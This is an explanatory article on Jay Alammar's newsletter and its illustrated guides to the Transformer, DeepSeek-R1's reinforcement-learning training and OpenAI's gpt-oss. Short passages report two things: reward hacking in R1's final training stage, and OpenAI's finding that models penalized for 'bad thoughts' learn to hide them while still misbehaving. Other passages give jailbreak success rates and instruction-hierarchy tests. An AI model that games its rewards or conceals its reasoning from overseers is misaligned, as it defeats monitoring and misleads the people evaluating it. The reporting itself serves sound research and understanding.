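# Jay Alammar's newsletter "Language Models &amp; Co."

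## Where the newsletter came from and how Alammar teaches

"Language Models & Co." is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence by Jay Alammar, a software engineer who has explained machine learning in pictures since the mid-2010s. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists its subject as "Large language models, their internals, and applications." It has few posts. The substantial ones either explain the parts of a new model in a long series of diagrams or use a worked example to show something one can do with existing models.

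A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. People use it to generate and analyse text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes training as removing a word from a text, having the network guess it, and adjusting the network after a wrong guess so that it guesses better next time. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, or weights. A model with only this training is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. If the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, it is an open-weight model.

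Almost all LLMs use the Transformer design, which stacks many layers. Each layer combines attention, which passes information between tokens, with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Alammar made his reputation by explaining this design in *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018).

### From software to teaching

Alammar studied computer science, worked as an engineer and started technology companies before he knew any machine learning. Google's decision in 2015 to make its machine learning software, TensorFlow, open source drew him to the field. In a February 2023 episode of the Practical AI podcast, *Applied NLP solutions & AI education*, he recalled that after a few months of study he wanted something to show how far he had come, so he wrote a tutorial. He said he might understand a fifth of a new paper from reading it, but explaining it in public forced him to understand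 it much more deeply because he did not want to publish anything incorrect.

The tutorials became a blog with the motto "Visualizing machine learning one concept at a time", and the blog led to jobs. The online school Udacity hired him for about two years to make lessons on deep learning and language. He later joined Cohere, a company that trains LLMs and sells access to them, mostly to other companies. One of Cohere's founders co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer. A 2025 PyData conference biography, *Jay Alammar*, gave his title as Director and Engineering Fellow. Much of his work at Cohere has also been teaching. He has advised companies on which uses of a model are reliable enough to build on, and made courses for their engineers. His job is relevant to the newsletter because two of its main posts explain models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, which compete with Cohere.

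### One explanation, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Google researchers, presented the Transformer as a system for translation. Alammar first shows it as a closed box that takes in a sentence in one language and puts out its translation. He then opens the box to show two stacks, six encoders that process the input and six decoders that write the output, and adds that there is "nothing magical about the number six". Next he opens a single encoder, which has two parts, a self-attention layer and a feed-forward network. He introduces numbers only at this point. Each word becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The lists in the original Transformer are 512 numbers long, and Alammar draws each as a row of four boxes in *The Illustrated Transformer*.

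Alammar shows what problem self-attention solves before he explains how it works. His example is the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". A person sees at once that "it" refers to the animal and not the street, but a program needs some way to connect the two words. A figure made from a trained model shows that as the top encoder processes "it", part of the attention falls on "The animal", and some information about the animal is added to the numbers that represent "it".

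The calculation behind that figure has six steps.

1. Multiply each word's embedding by three matrices of trained weights. This gives the word three shorter lists of 64 numbers, its query, key and value.
2. To process one word, take the dot product of its query with the key of every word in the sentence: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Each dot product is a score.
3. Divide the scores by 8, the square root of 64, which keeps training stable.
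4. Apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. Multiply each word's value by its weight.
6. Add up the weighted values. The sum is the layer's output for the word.

In a two-word input, the first word might score 112 against itself and 96 against the second word. Dividing by 8 gives 14 and 12, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output for the first word is then about 88 percent its own value and 12 percent the second word's. For "it" in the example sentence, the trained matrices give "animal" a good share of the weight.

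Alammar next packs the embeddings of the whole sentence into one matrix and shows that steps two to six shrink to a single line:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the words' queries, keys and values, with one row per word. Z holds the outputs, and d is the length of a key. "Attention Is All You Need" defines attention with this formula. Alammar introduces it only after his pictures have explained the procedure it summarizes.

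Two refinements complete the mechanism, and current models still use both. First, the Transformer runs the calculation eight times in parallel, each time with different matrices. These parallel copies are called attention heads, and another matrix merges their results. In the example, one head links "it" mostly to "the animal", while another links it to "tired". Second, attention in the decoder can reach only earlier positions. The model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so it cannot copy the word it is supposed to predict. In a follow-up post, *The Illustrated GPT-2*, Alammar explained that OpenAI's GPT-2 has no encoders, only a stack of decoders. Later GPT models have the same basic design.

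### What the simplification costs

Alammar says at the start that he will "oversimplify things a bit" for readers without a background in the subject. Mostly this means leaving things out until the reader needs them, which does no harm. In a few places, though, he replaces a fact with something easier. For instance, training requires measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the right answer, and Alammar writes that "We simply subtract one from the other." This gives a beginner the right idea but the wrong formula. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Alammar does name cross-entropy in the next sentence, and subtraction does appear one step later in the mathematics, in calculating which way to adjust the scores.

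Other slips are harder to defend as teaching. Alammar writes that a word will "clearly" get the highest attention weight at its own position, but nothing in the six steps guarantees that, and his example of "it" and "animal" is some evidence against it. He also describes the signal for word order as a pattern the model learns, although the pattern in his figures comes from fixed sine and cosine functions. He corrected that part of the post once before, in July 2020, by adding a note that his figure followed one software version of the Transformer, which puts the sine and cosine values in separate halves, whereas the paper interleaves them. These slips wouldn't mislead a reader about what a Transformer does, but they could mislead someone who tried to build one from the post alone. Alammar links to the paper and to working code for those readers.

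### How he makes the pictures

In Data Science Dojo's interview *RAG, AI Education & Transformation Within Industry*, recorded around the end of 2024, Alammar said that almost every picture on the blog is its sixth or seventh version. He can see what is wrong with a drawing only once it is on the screen, so it matters a great deal that he can make new versions quickly. He says a turning point came when he watched Luis Serrano, a colleague at Udacity, plan a lesson and, around the same time, started using Apple's slide program Keynote. He gives the intuition before any mathematics or code because papers that went straight into detail used to intimidate him.

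Alammar told Practical AI that Andrej Karpathy's essay on recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing text, first convinced him that software could write coherently. He also cited as influences Chris Olah's articles and a tutorial in which Andrew Trask built a neural network in 13 lines of Python. He advised beginners to imitate the writers who had helped them, as the Beatles played covers for years, and to publish early instead of waiting for a masterpiece. He thinks of his own posts as "gentle on-ramps" for people arriving from other fields, such as programmers who have never trained a model.

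Alammar made the case more formally in 2021 in a paper, *Machine learning research communication via illustrated and interactive web articles*, for Rethinking ML Papers, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. In the abstract, posted on the workshop's site, he argues that researchers struggle to get their work noticed and that readers struggle to keep up with the volume of research. He proposes publishing each piece of research in several forms, including still pictures, animations, interactive figures, notebooks of runnable code and finished software. As evidence, he cites more than three million reads of the articles he made this way. That is a large number for technical writing about neural networks, but it doesn't measure how much readers understood.

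Owen Lockwood argued nearly the opposite in the talk listed just before Alammar's in ICLR's *Contributed Talks*. He blamed the trouble with machine learning papers on the incentives of researchers and publishers, and thought new formats would probably worsen existing inequities if those incentives stayed the same. Alammar's own experience partly supports this objection. His most ambitious work of that period was a pair of interactive articles on what happens inside language models, built with Ecco, a software package he wrote for the purpose. One figure lets the reader follow how GPT-2's next word rises through the rankings from layer to layer. In late 2024 he told Data Science Dojo that interactive pieces took a lot of time, that he had not been able to invest in them as much, and that the graphical explanations had worked best. Researchers whose careers depend on papers are unlikely to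 adopt a format that even its advocate finds too time-consuming.

### From mailing list to newsletter

The newsletter began when Alammar moved his blog's mailing list to Substack. He told subscribers about the move in "What a Time for Language Models" and said he owed them an update. The next letter that Reletter lists, "We're Writing a Book!", announced a project with Maarten Grootendorst, who created BERTopic, a popular program for sorting large collections of documents by topic. "LLM Tokenizers, Semantic Search Course, And book update #2" followed. Tokenizers are programs that split text into tokens, and semantic search finds documents by meaning instead of by matching keywords.

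Reletter gives only rough ages for the three letters, but the book's timetable narrows the dates. The two authors began writing in early 2023, so the announcement almost certainly dates from that year, and the letter about the move probably does too. Just before Christmas, Grootendorst told his own readers in a progress report that Alammar had already written one. If he meant the letter on tokenizers, it dates from the second half of 2023.

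The 428-page book, *Hands-On Large Language Models* (2024), uses the same method as the blog. Announcing it in his own newsletter, Grootendorst wrote that he and Alammar cared more about understanding a technique than about writing down its equations. By his count, the first five chapters were half text, a quarter pictures and a quarter code. The third chapter updates *The Illustrated Transformer* to cover changes such as rotary position embeddings, a newer way of giving the model the order of the words.

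Alammar used the newsletter for news and his blog for long explanations until January 2025, when he published "The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1" on Substack after a weekend with the model's paper. By then, even the newest piece on the blog's front page was old. It was about redrawing video game graphics with image generators. Later in 2025, he published an illustrated guide to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and a map of the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, both on Substack. These are the newsletter's main posts, but there may be others.

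The new explanations have contributed to books, as the Transformer post did. Grootendorst's *Books* lists a volume on DeepSeek, with almost 120 illustrations, that he and Alammar made for Chinese readers. Their second book for O'Reilly, *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents*, came out in September 2026. It is mainly about agents, systems in which an LLM plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. It also covers reasoning models and reinforcement learning, both of which Alammar had to explain when he wrote about DeepSeek-R1.

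## The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1: how a reasoning model is trained

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The extra tokens let the model do more computation on a hard problem, which helps most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known reasoning model, but OpenAI didn't publish its training method. On 20 January 2025, as Maggie Appleton noted in *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched or beat o1 on several major tests. R1 was an open-weight model, and DeepSeek described its training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Alammar explained the paper in *The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1* later that month.

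### The usual recipe and three additions

Alammar begins with the recipe behind most LLMs, which has three steps.

1. Next-token training on a huge amount of web text produces a base model.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it further on examples that pair a prompt with a good answer. The model learns to follow instructions.
3. In preference tuning, the developer adjusts the model towards the kinds of answers that people prefer.

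DeepSeek followed this recipe for R1. It started from the base model of its earlier DeepSeek-V3, a stack of 61 decoder blocks that mostly use mixture-of-experts layers, and changed how it carried out the other two steps. Alammar highlights the 600,000 long reasoning examples DeepSeek used for SFT, the unnamed interim model that wrote them, and the large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) that made that model good enough to do so. In RL, a program or another model scores the outputs of the model in training, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

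This order runs backwards, since the RL came before the 600,000 examples. Alammar starts from what the finished model needed and asks where it came from. Paying people to write that many long solutions would have been very expensive, so DeepSeek needed a model that could write them, and it had few examples to train that model on. (DeepSeek later put the computing cost of creating its SFT data at about $10,000.)

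DeepSeek began the RL with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which it trained the base model directly with RL, without SFT. A short prompt template told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason. DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. According to the January paper, RL raised the share of correct attempts from 15.6% to 71.0%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives the final figure as 77.9%. It also reports that scores jumped late in training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which may explain the difference.

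Alammar's description of R1-Zero as "competitive with o1" is fair for mathematics, where an early version of o1 scored 74.4% on the same examination. In programming, R1-Zero was well behind, with a rating of 1,444 on the competition site Codeforces against 1,843 for o1.

### Four answers to a sorting problem

To show how a model can improve without worked solutions, Alammar uses a prompt that asks for Python code to sort a list of numbers and put 42 at the start. Given 3, 1 and 2, the program should return 42, 1, 2 and 3. The model in training writes four answers:

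1. The first is not code at all.
2. The second is code, but not in Python.
3. The third is Python code that fails its unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A program that added 42 before sorting would fail, because 42 would end up last.
4. The fourth passes the tests.

Software can check all of these answers automatically. A linter, a program that looks for errors in code, can reject the first two, and running the tests separates the third from the fourth. Alammar adds that another LLM could write the tests, and that a developer could also time the programs and favour the faster ones. Each training update uses the results to make answers like the fourth more likely and answers like the others less likely. DeepSeek did this with many prompts over thousands of steps.

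The list of checks is Alammar's own illustration, and DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero were simpler. An accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In programming, a program ran the model's code on prepared test cases. A format reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek describes no separate reward for valid syntax or speed. If the accuracy reward for code was also 1 or 0, Alammar's first three answers would all have received 0, although his sequence suggests that each is better than the one before.

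His idea about LLM-written tests was close to what DeepSeek did. In appendices it later added to the paper, DeepSeek explains that it had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases for competition problems. It then used people's correct submissions to remove invalid tests and their incorrect submissions to choose tests that caught mistakes.

### How scores become updates

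Alammar writes that the signals improve the model but doesn't explain how. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the first should expect to do. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, which makes training expensive. GRPO uses an average instead. The model answers the same question several times (16 times for R1-Zero), and each answer gets an "advantage":

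Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all rewards in the group. Suppose Alammar's four answers earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four answers fail, none is better than the average and the group provides no signal. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

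The update then tries to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ for a good answer increases the quantity only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. This limit keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

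Alammar's post doesn't mention any of this. The online guide *deepseek r1 for beginners* does, using one of his pictures, but it confuses the reward model with the critic. It says GRPO removes the reward model, when GRPO actually removes the critic. DeepSeek used reward models alongside GRPO in the last stage of R1's training.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

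1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable reasoning examples, which it called cold-start data. Some came from R1-Zero, after people and another LLM had rewritten them.
2. It applied the same kind of RL as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This produced the interim model.
3. The interim model answered a large set of prompts several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, about 600,000 of them, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
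4. It ran a final stage of RL on both reasoning problems and general requests.

In discussing the first stage, Alammar asks why DeepSeek needed RL if it already had reasoning examples. He answers that it had too few. He guesses that the cold-start set held 5,000 examples (the paper gives only "thousands"), far short of 600,000.

Guo and colleagues later published scores for each stage. In their paper the unnamed interim model has a name, R1 Dev2.

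| Model | Training it had received | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 (interim) | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

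The table supports Alammar's description of the interim model as strong at reasoning but worse at other tasks. It also shows that improving readability initially lowered AIME scores. The model with only cold-start training scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero, and RL then made up most of the difference.

In the third stage, according to DeepSeek's paper, the company returned to the base model and fine-tuned it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, mistakenly says that DeepSeek fine-tuned the interim model itself. Alammar correctly explains that the interim model contributed only training examples to R1. He leaves out the 200,000 other examples, which covered writing, factual questions and translation and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data. His readers might therefore think that R1 learned general tasks only in the final RL stage. That is roughly true on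 AlpacaEval, where the final stage brought most of the gain. But Guo and colleagues credit the non-reasoning and software engineering examples with much of the improvement on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, where the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% before the final stage began.

### The final stage and safety

For general requests in the final stage, DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because no program can check whether a poem is good or a piece of advice is harmful. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which DeepSeek-V3 had picked the better one, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking, where the model scores well without giving better answers. In one run, the helpfulness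 score went up while performance on Codeforces problems went down.

Alammar covers safety in part of one sentence, mentioning that this stage has a safety reward model "not unlike the Llama models". He omits relevant details from the January paper. DeepSeek had the safety model judge the whole response, including the chain of thought, while the helpfulness model judged only the final summary. The safety training also made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, where it scored 63.7%. DeepSeek estimated that it would have scored above 70% without that training.

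Months after the post, DeepSeek reported in the revised paper that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions in its own safety test. When testers added jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to get around a model's safety training, the figure rose to 85.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 22.0% to 30.4% in the same test. DeepSeek's own service puts a separate filter around R1, which cut the jailbreak figure to 4.3%, but people who download the weights don't get that filter. Alammar couldn't have known these numbers in January 2025, but he doesn't discuss what open weights mean for safety, even though the first reason he gives for calling R1 a major release is that anyone can download it.

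### Why RL worked without worked examples

Alammar writes that better models had always depended on training data, so R1-Zero's success needs explaining. He says it succeeded because base models had become good enough and because answers to reasoning problems can be checked automatically.

DeepSeek's experience supports the second reason. The company kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking, and it left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Some labels were still necessary, because the program that scored the answers needed a reference answer for each of the 26,000 mathematics questions in DeepSeek's RL data.

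The base model matters too, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that contains no correct answer. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of its attempts, about 93% of groups of 16 will contain at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% will. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly suggests that this kind of RL is unlikely to draw advanced reasoning out of GPT-2, an extreme case.

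In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL with automatically checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the base model's abilities more reliably. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL model will solve only A.

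Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of them than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the RL models produced. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

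If this holds for R1-Zero, Alammar's first reason is stronger than he made it, because the base model could already produce the solutions, if only rarely. But Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero has 671 billion, so the result may not fully apply to it.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RL favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. On this view, pass@k misses part of the improvement because it also counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. The hand-checked solutions are some evidence against this, though there were few of them.

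*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) presented a stronger challenge. The researchers tracked individual problems through training and found that some problems the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. The model stopped solving other problems as training went on, which hid these gains in the total. When the researchers limited training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems than the base model, even with 256 attempts each. Training on problems the model already often solved could increase the number it stopped solving.

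*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these, RL can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears in any group. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that longer training might help because, once the most likely tokens have stabilized, updates can shift to promising tokens that started with low probabilities.

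RL can therefore teach a model to solve new problems, but the standard methods in these studies often lost more solvable problems than they gained. *The Invisible Leash* reports a net loss of solved questions across its benchmarks, even though single-attempt accuracy improved. A November 2026 study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RL changed which outputs the models produced but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors much the same. These findings fit Alammar's emphasis on the base model.

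Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a small model distilled from R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts each had. DeepSeek had made six such models, without RL, by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the same 800,000 examples it used for R1. It also compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% when distilled instead. Alammar mentions the distilled versions in his first paragraph but never explains how DeepSeek made them.

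## The Illustrated GPT-OSS: how an open model is built and how it reads messages

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Alammar explained them that month in "The Illustrated GPT-OSS". In its guide *Gpt-Oss, The First Open-Weight Reasoning Model from OpenAI* (2025), the cloud computing company DigitalOcean recommends the post for its pictures of the models' architecture and message format. According to DigitalOcean, Alammar explains the format through three kinds of user: people who chat with a model, developers who build applications on it, and people who train it further.

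OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the technical details of how the models are built and how they read messages. It reports that the larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explained the same models in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* the week they were released.

### Four experts out of 128

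Like GPT-2, the gpt-oss models are stacks of decoders. Where GPT-2 has a single feed-forward network in each layer, they have a mixture of experts, which consists of many feed-forward networks side by side (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. There are 128 experts in each layer of gpt-oss-120b and 32 in each layer of gpt-oss-20b. In the larger model, a layer handles a token like this:

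1. The token arrives as a list of 2,880 numbers. The router multiplies the list by a matrix of trained weights, which gives a score for each of the 128 experts.
2. The router keeps the four experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over those four scores gives each expert its weight.
4. The four experts process the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

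If x is the token's list of numbers, sᵢ the score of expert i and Eᵢ(x) its output, the result is

y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x), with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where both sums cover only the four chosen experts. Suppose their scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The weights are then about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the softmax covered all 128 experts and the other 124 had scores of 0, the chosen four would have only 23% of the weight between them, and the layer's output would shrink.

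The router chooses experts for each token in every layer, so a token passes through 144 of the 4,608 experts in gpt-oss-120b.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 4 of 128 | 4 of 32 |
| Parameters in the experts (billions) | 114.71 | 19.12 |
| Expert parameters used per token | 3.58 | 2.39 |
| Attention parameters, all used | 0.96 | 0.64 |
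| Parameters that turn the result into a next token, all used | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total used per token | 5.13 | 3.61 |
| Total in the model | 116.83 | 20.91 |
| Share used per token | 4.4% | 17.3% |

The smaller model uses a larger share because it picks the same number of experts from a smaller set. Each expert has about 25 million parameters in both models. As a result, gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token.

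This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all of them in memory. OpenAI reduced the memory needed by storing the experts' weights in a compact format that takes 4.25 bits per parameter. The larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per parameter, but with the compact format it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes.

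The design also reduces the compute and memory that attention needs. In every second layer, a token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, while the other layers cover up to 131,072. Each layer has 64 attention heads, but groups of eight share one set of keys and values, so the model has fewer of them to store as it generates text.

OpenAI also changed the softmax inside attention. In the original Transformer, a token's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even if nothing in the text is relevant. Each head in gpt-oss has an extra trained number that goes into the softmax alongside the scores. If the scores are 14 and 12, as in the two-word example from "The Illustrated Transformer", and the extra number is 14, the weights fall from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.47 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.47 goes to no token. Raschka read the code and found that these "attention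 sinks" are not tokens in gpt-oss. DigitalOcean describes them as tokens at the start of the text, which is how they work in some other models.

### A weather question in Harmony

A model that reasons and uses tools has to keep separate its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and answer. DeepSeek had R1-Zero put its reasoning between two markers. OpenAI's Harmony format gives every message a role, which shows where it comes from. The model's own messages also have a channel, which shows who they are for.

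OpenAI's guide to the format uses a question about the weather in Tokyo. The example stops when the weather data arrives, so the last row below adds the answer that should follow.

| Role | Channel | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| System | None | The model's name, the date, the end of its training data (June 2024), the reasoning level and the permitted channels |
| Developer | None | An instruction to answer in riddles, and descriptions of two functions, one for the user's location and one for the weather |
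| User | None | The question about Tokyo |
| Assistant | Analysis | A note that the question calls for the weather function |
| Assistant | Commentary | A call to the function, with Tokyo as the location |
| Tool | Commentary | The function's result, 20 degrees and sunny |
| Assistant | Final | A riddle about a sunny day at 20 degrees |

The model writes the function call, but the developer's software has to run the function and send back the result. OpenAI's example uses one name to define the function, another to call it and a third to label the result, so anyone who copies the example should check the names.

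All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. The sequence stops just after the opening of a new assistant message, and the model predicts what comes next, including the name of the channel. Other software then sorts the output by channel. So gpt-oss still predicts one token at a time, as GPT-2 did, and it learned the pattern of a conversation in training.

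A line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", sets the reasoning level. The default is medium (Harvey, 2025, *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models*). OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains of thought at higher levels, but the effect depends on the task. On the 2025 AIME, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. On MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9% at low to 90.0% at high, probably because more thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. The smaller model sometimes did worse with more reasoning. In a test of handling airline customers' requests, its score fell from 42.6% at medium to 38.0% at high.

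In Harmony, the instructions that most developers call the system prompt belong in the developer message. A company that hosts the model can use the separate system message to set rules that rank above those of the developers who use its service.

If instructions conflict, the system message takes priority, followed by the developer message, the user, the assistant and finally the tools. OpenAI taught the models this ranking with examples of conflicting messages, but they learned it imperfectly, and nothing in the software enforces it. In one test, the system message told the model not to write "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to make it write the phrase anyway. The larger model passed 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, against 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message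 than they are with o4-mini.

### What each kind of user sees

Users of a chat application normally see their own question and the text in the final channel. They may also see a preamble, a short notice of which tools the model is about to use. The model writes preambles in the commentary channel, which also carries function calls, so an application that shows only the model's final channel would omit the preambles. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on the Hugging Face model site, quotes OpenAI's guide on this point. It also describes several differences between the guide and the model's published template, mostly in how they handle tools.

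Developers write the developer message, run the functions and receive the model's reasoning along with its answer. If they use a hosted service or a program such as Ollama, which runs models on a personal computer, that software formats the messages. Developers who do the formatting themselves must also manage the reasoning. In a guide to the raw chain of thought, OpenAI tells them to delete analysis messages from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer, but to keep analysis messages while a tool call is in progress, because the model uses its reasoning to decide what to do with the result.

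People who train the models further work with the whole sequence, including special tokens, and have to write their examples in the same format. OpenAI says the models will not work correctly without Harmony. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, from the documentation of a training toolkit, explains gpt-oss separately because older templates usually have only system, user and assistant roles. heise online's *GPT-OSS*, an assessment by a German technology site, calls Harmony much more flexible than earlier formats but points out that it adds many tokens.

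### Why the analysis channel is not for users

OpenAI decided not to train the models' chains of thought to look acceptable. It had found in earlier research that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Developers may have a better chance of noticing misbehaviour if nobody trains the reasoning to look good.

However, text in the analysis channel doesn't meet the safety standard OpenAI sets for final answers. OpenAI says it may contain made-up information and language that conflicts with its safety policies. The text may also reveal rules from the developer's instructions that users shouldn't see. OpenAI tells developers not to show this text to users unless they first filter, moderate or summarize it.

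DeepSeek did the opposite with R1, whose safety reward model judged the chain of thought as well as the answer. That probably makes R1's reasoning safer to display. But if OpenAI is right about hidden thoughts, it also makes the reasoning less reliable as a warning sign.

Some people will want to undo an open-weight model's safety training by training it further, and OpenAI can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried this itself. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, and trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risks. This finding is about dangerous capabilities and doesn't mean that the model's refusals would survive such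 training.

### Raschka's article and "The Illustrated GPT-2"

Raschka starts from GPT-2 and makes one change at a time until he arrives at gpt-oss. Besides the mixture of experts and the two savings in attention, he covers four smaller changes:

- **Dropout:** GPT-2's developers randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it would not memorize its data. Current LLMs usually see each text only once, so they have little need for this.
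- **Word order:** GPT-2 adds a trained list of numbers for each position. In gpt-oss, rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the position.
- **Activation function:** Each expert uses SwiGLU, a version of the feed-forward network in which one set of results multiplies another. Raschka credits this multiplication with better performance from fewer parameters.
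- **Normalization:** A simpler calculation, RMSNorm, keeps the numbers inside the network in a reasonable range at lower cost.

He then compares gpt-oss-20b with a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The Qwen model has twice as many layers and picks eight of 128 small experts, while gpt-oss-20b picks four of 32 large ones. Raschka finds this surprising, since recent work favours many small experts. He thinks OpenAI concentrated on the larger model and made the smaller one by reducing the number of layers and experts. The experts are the same size in both OpenAI models, which fits that explanation.

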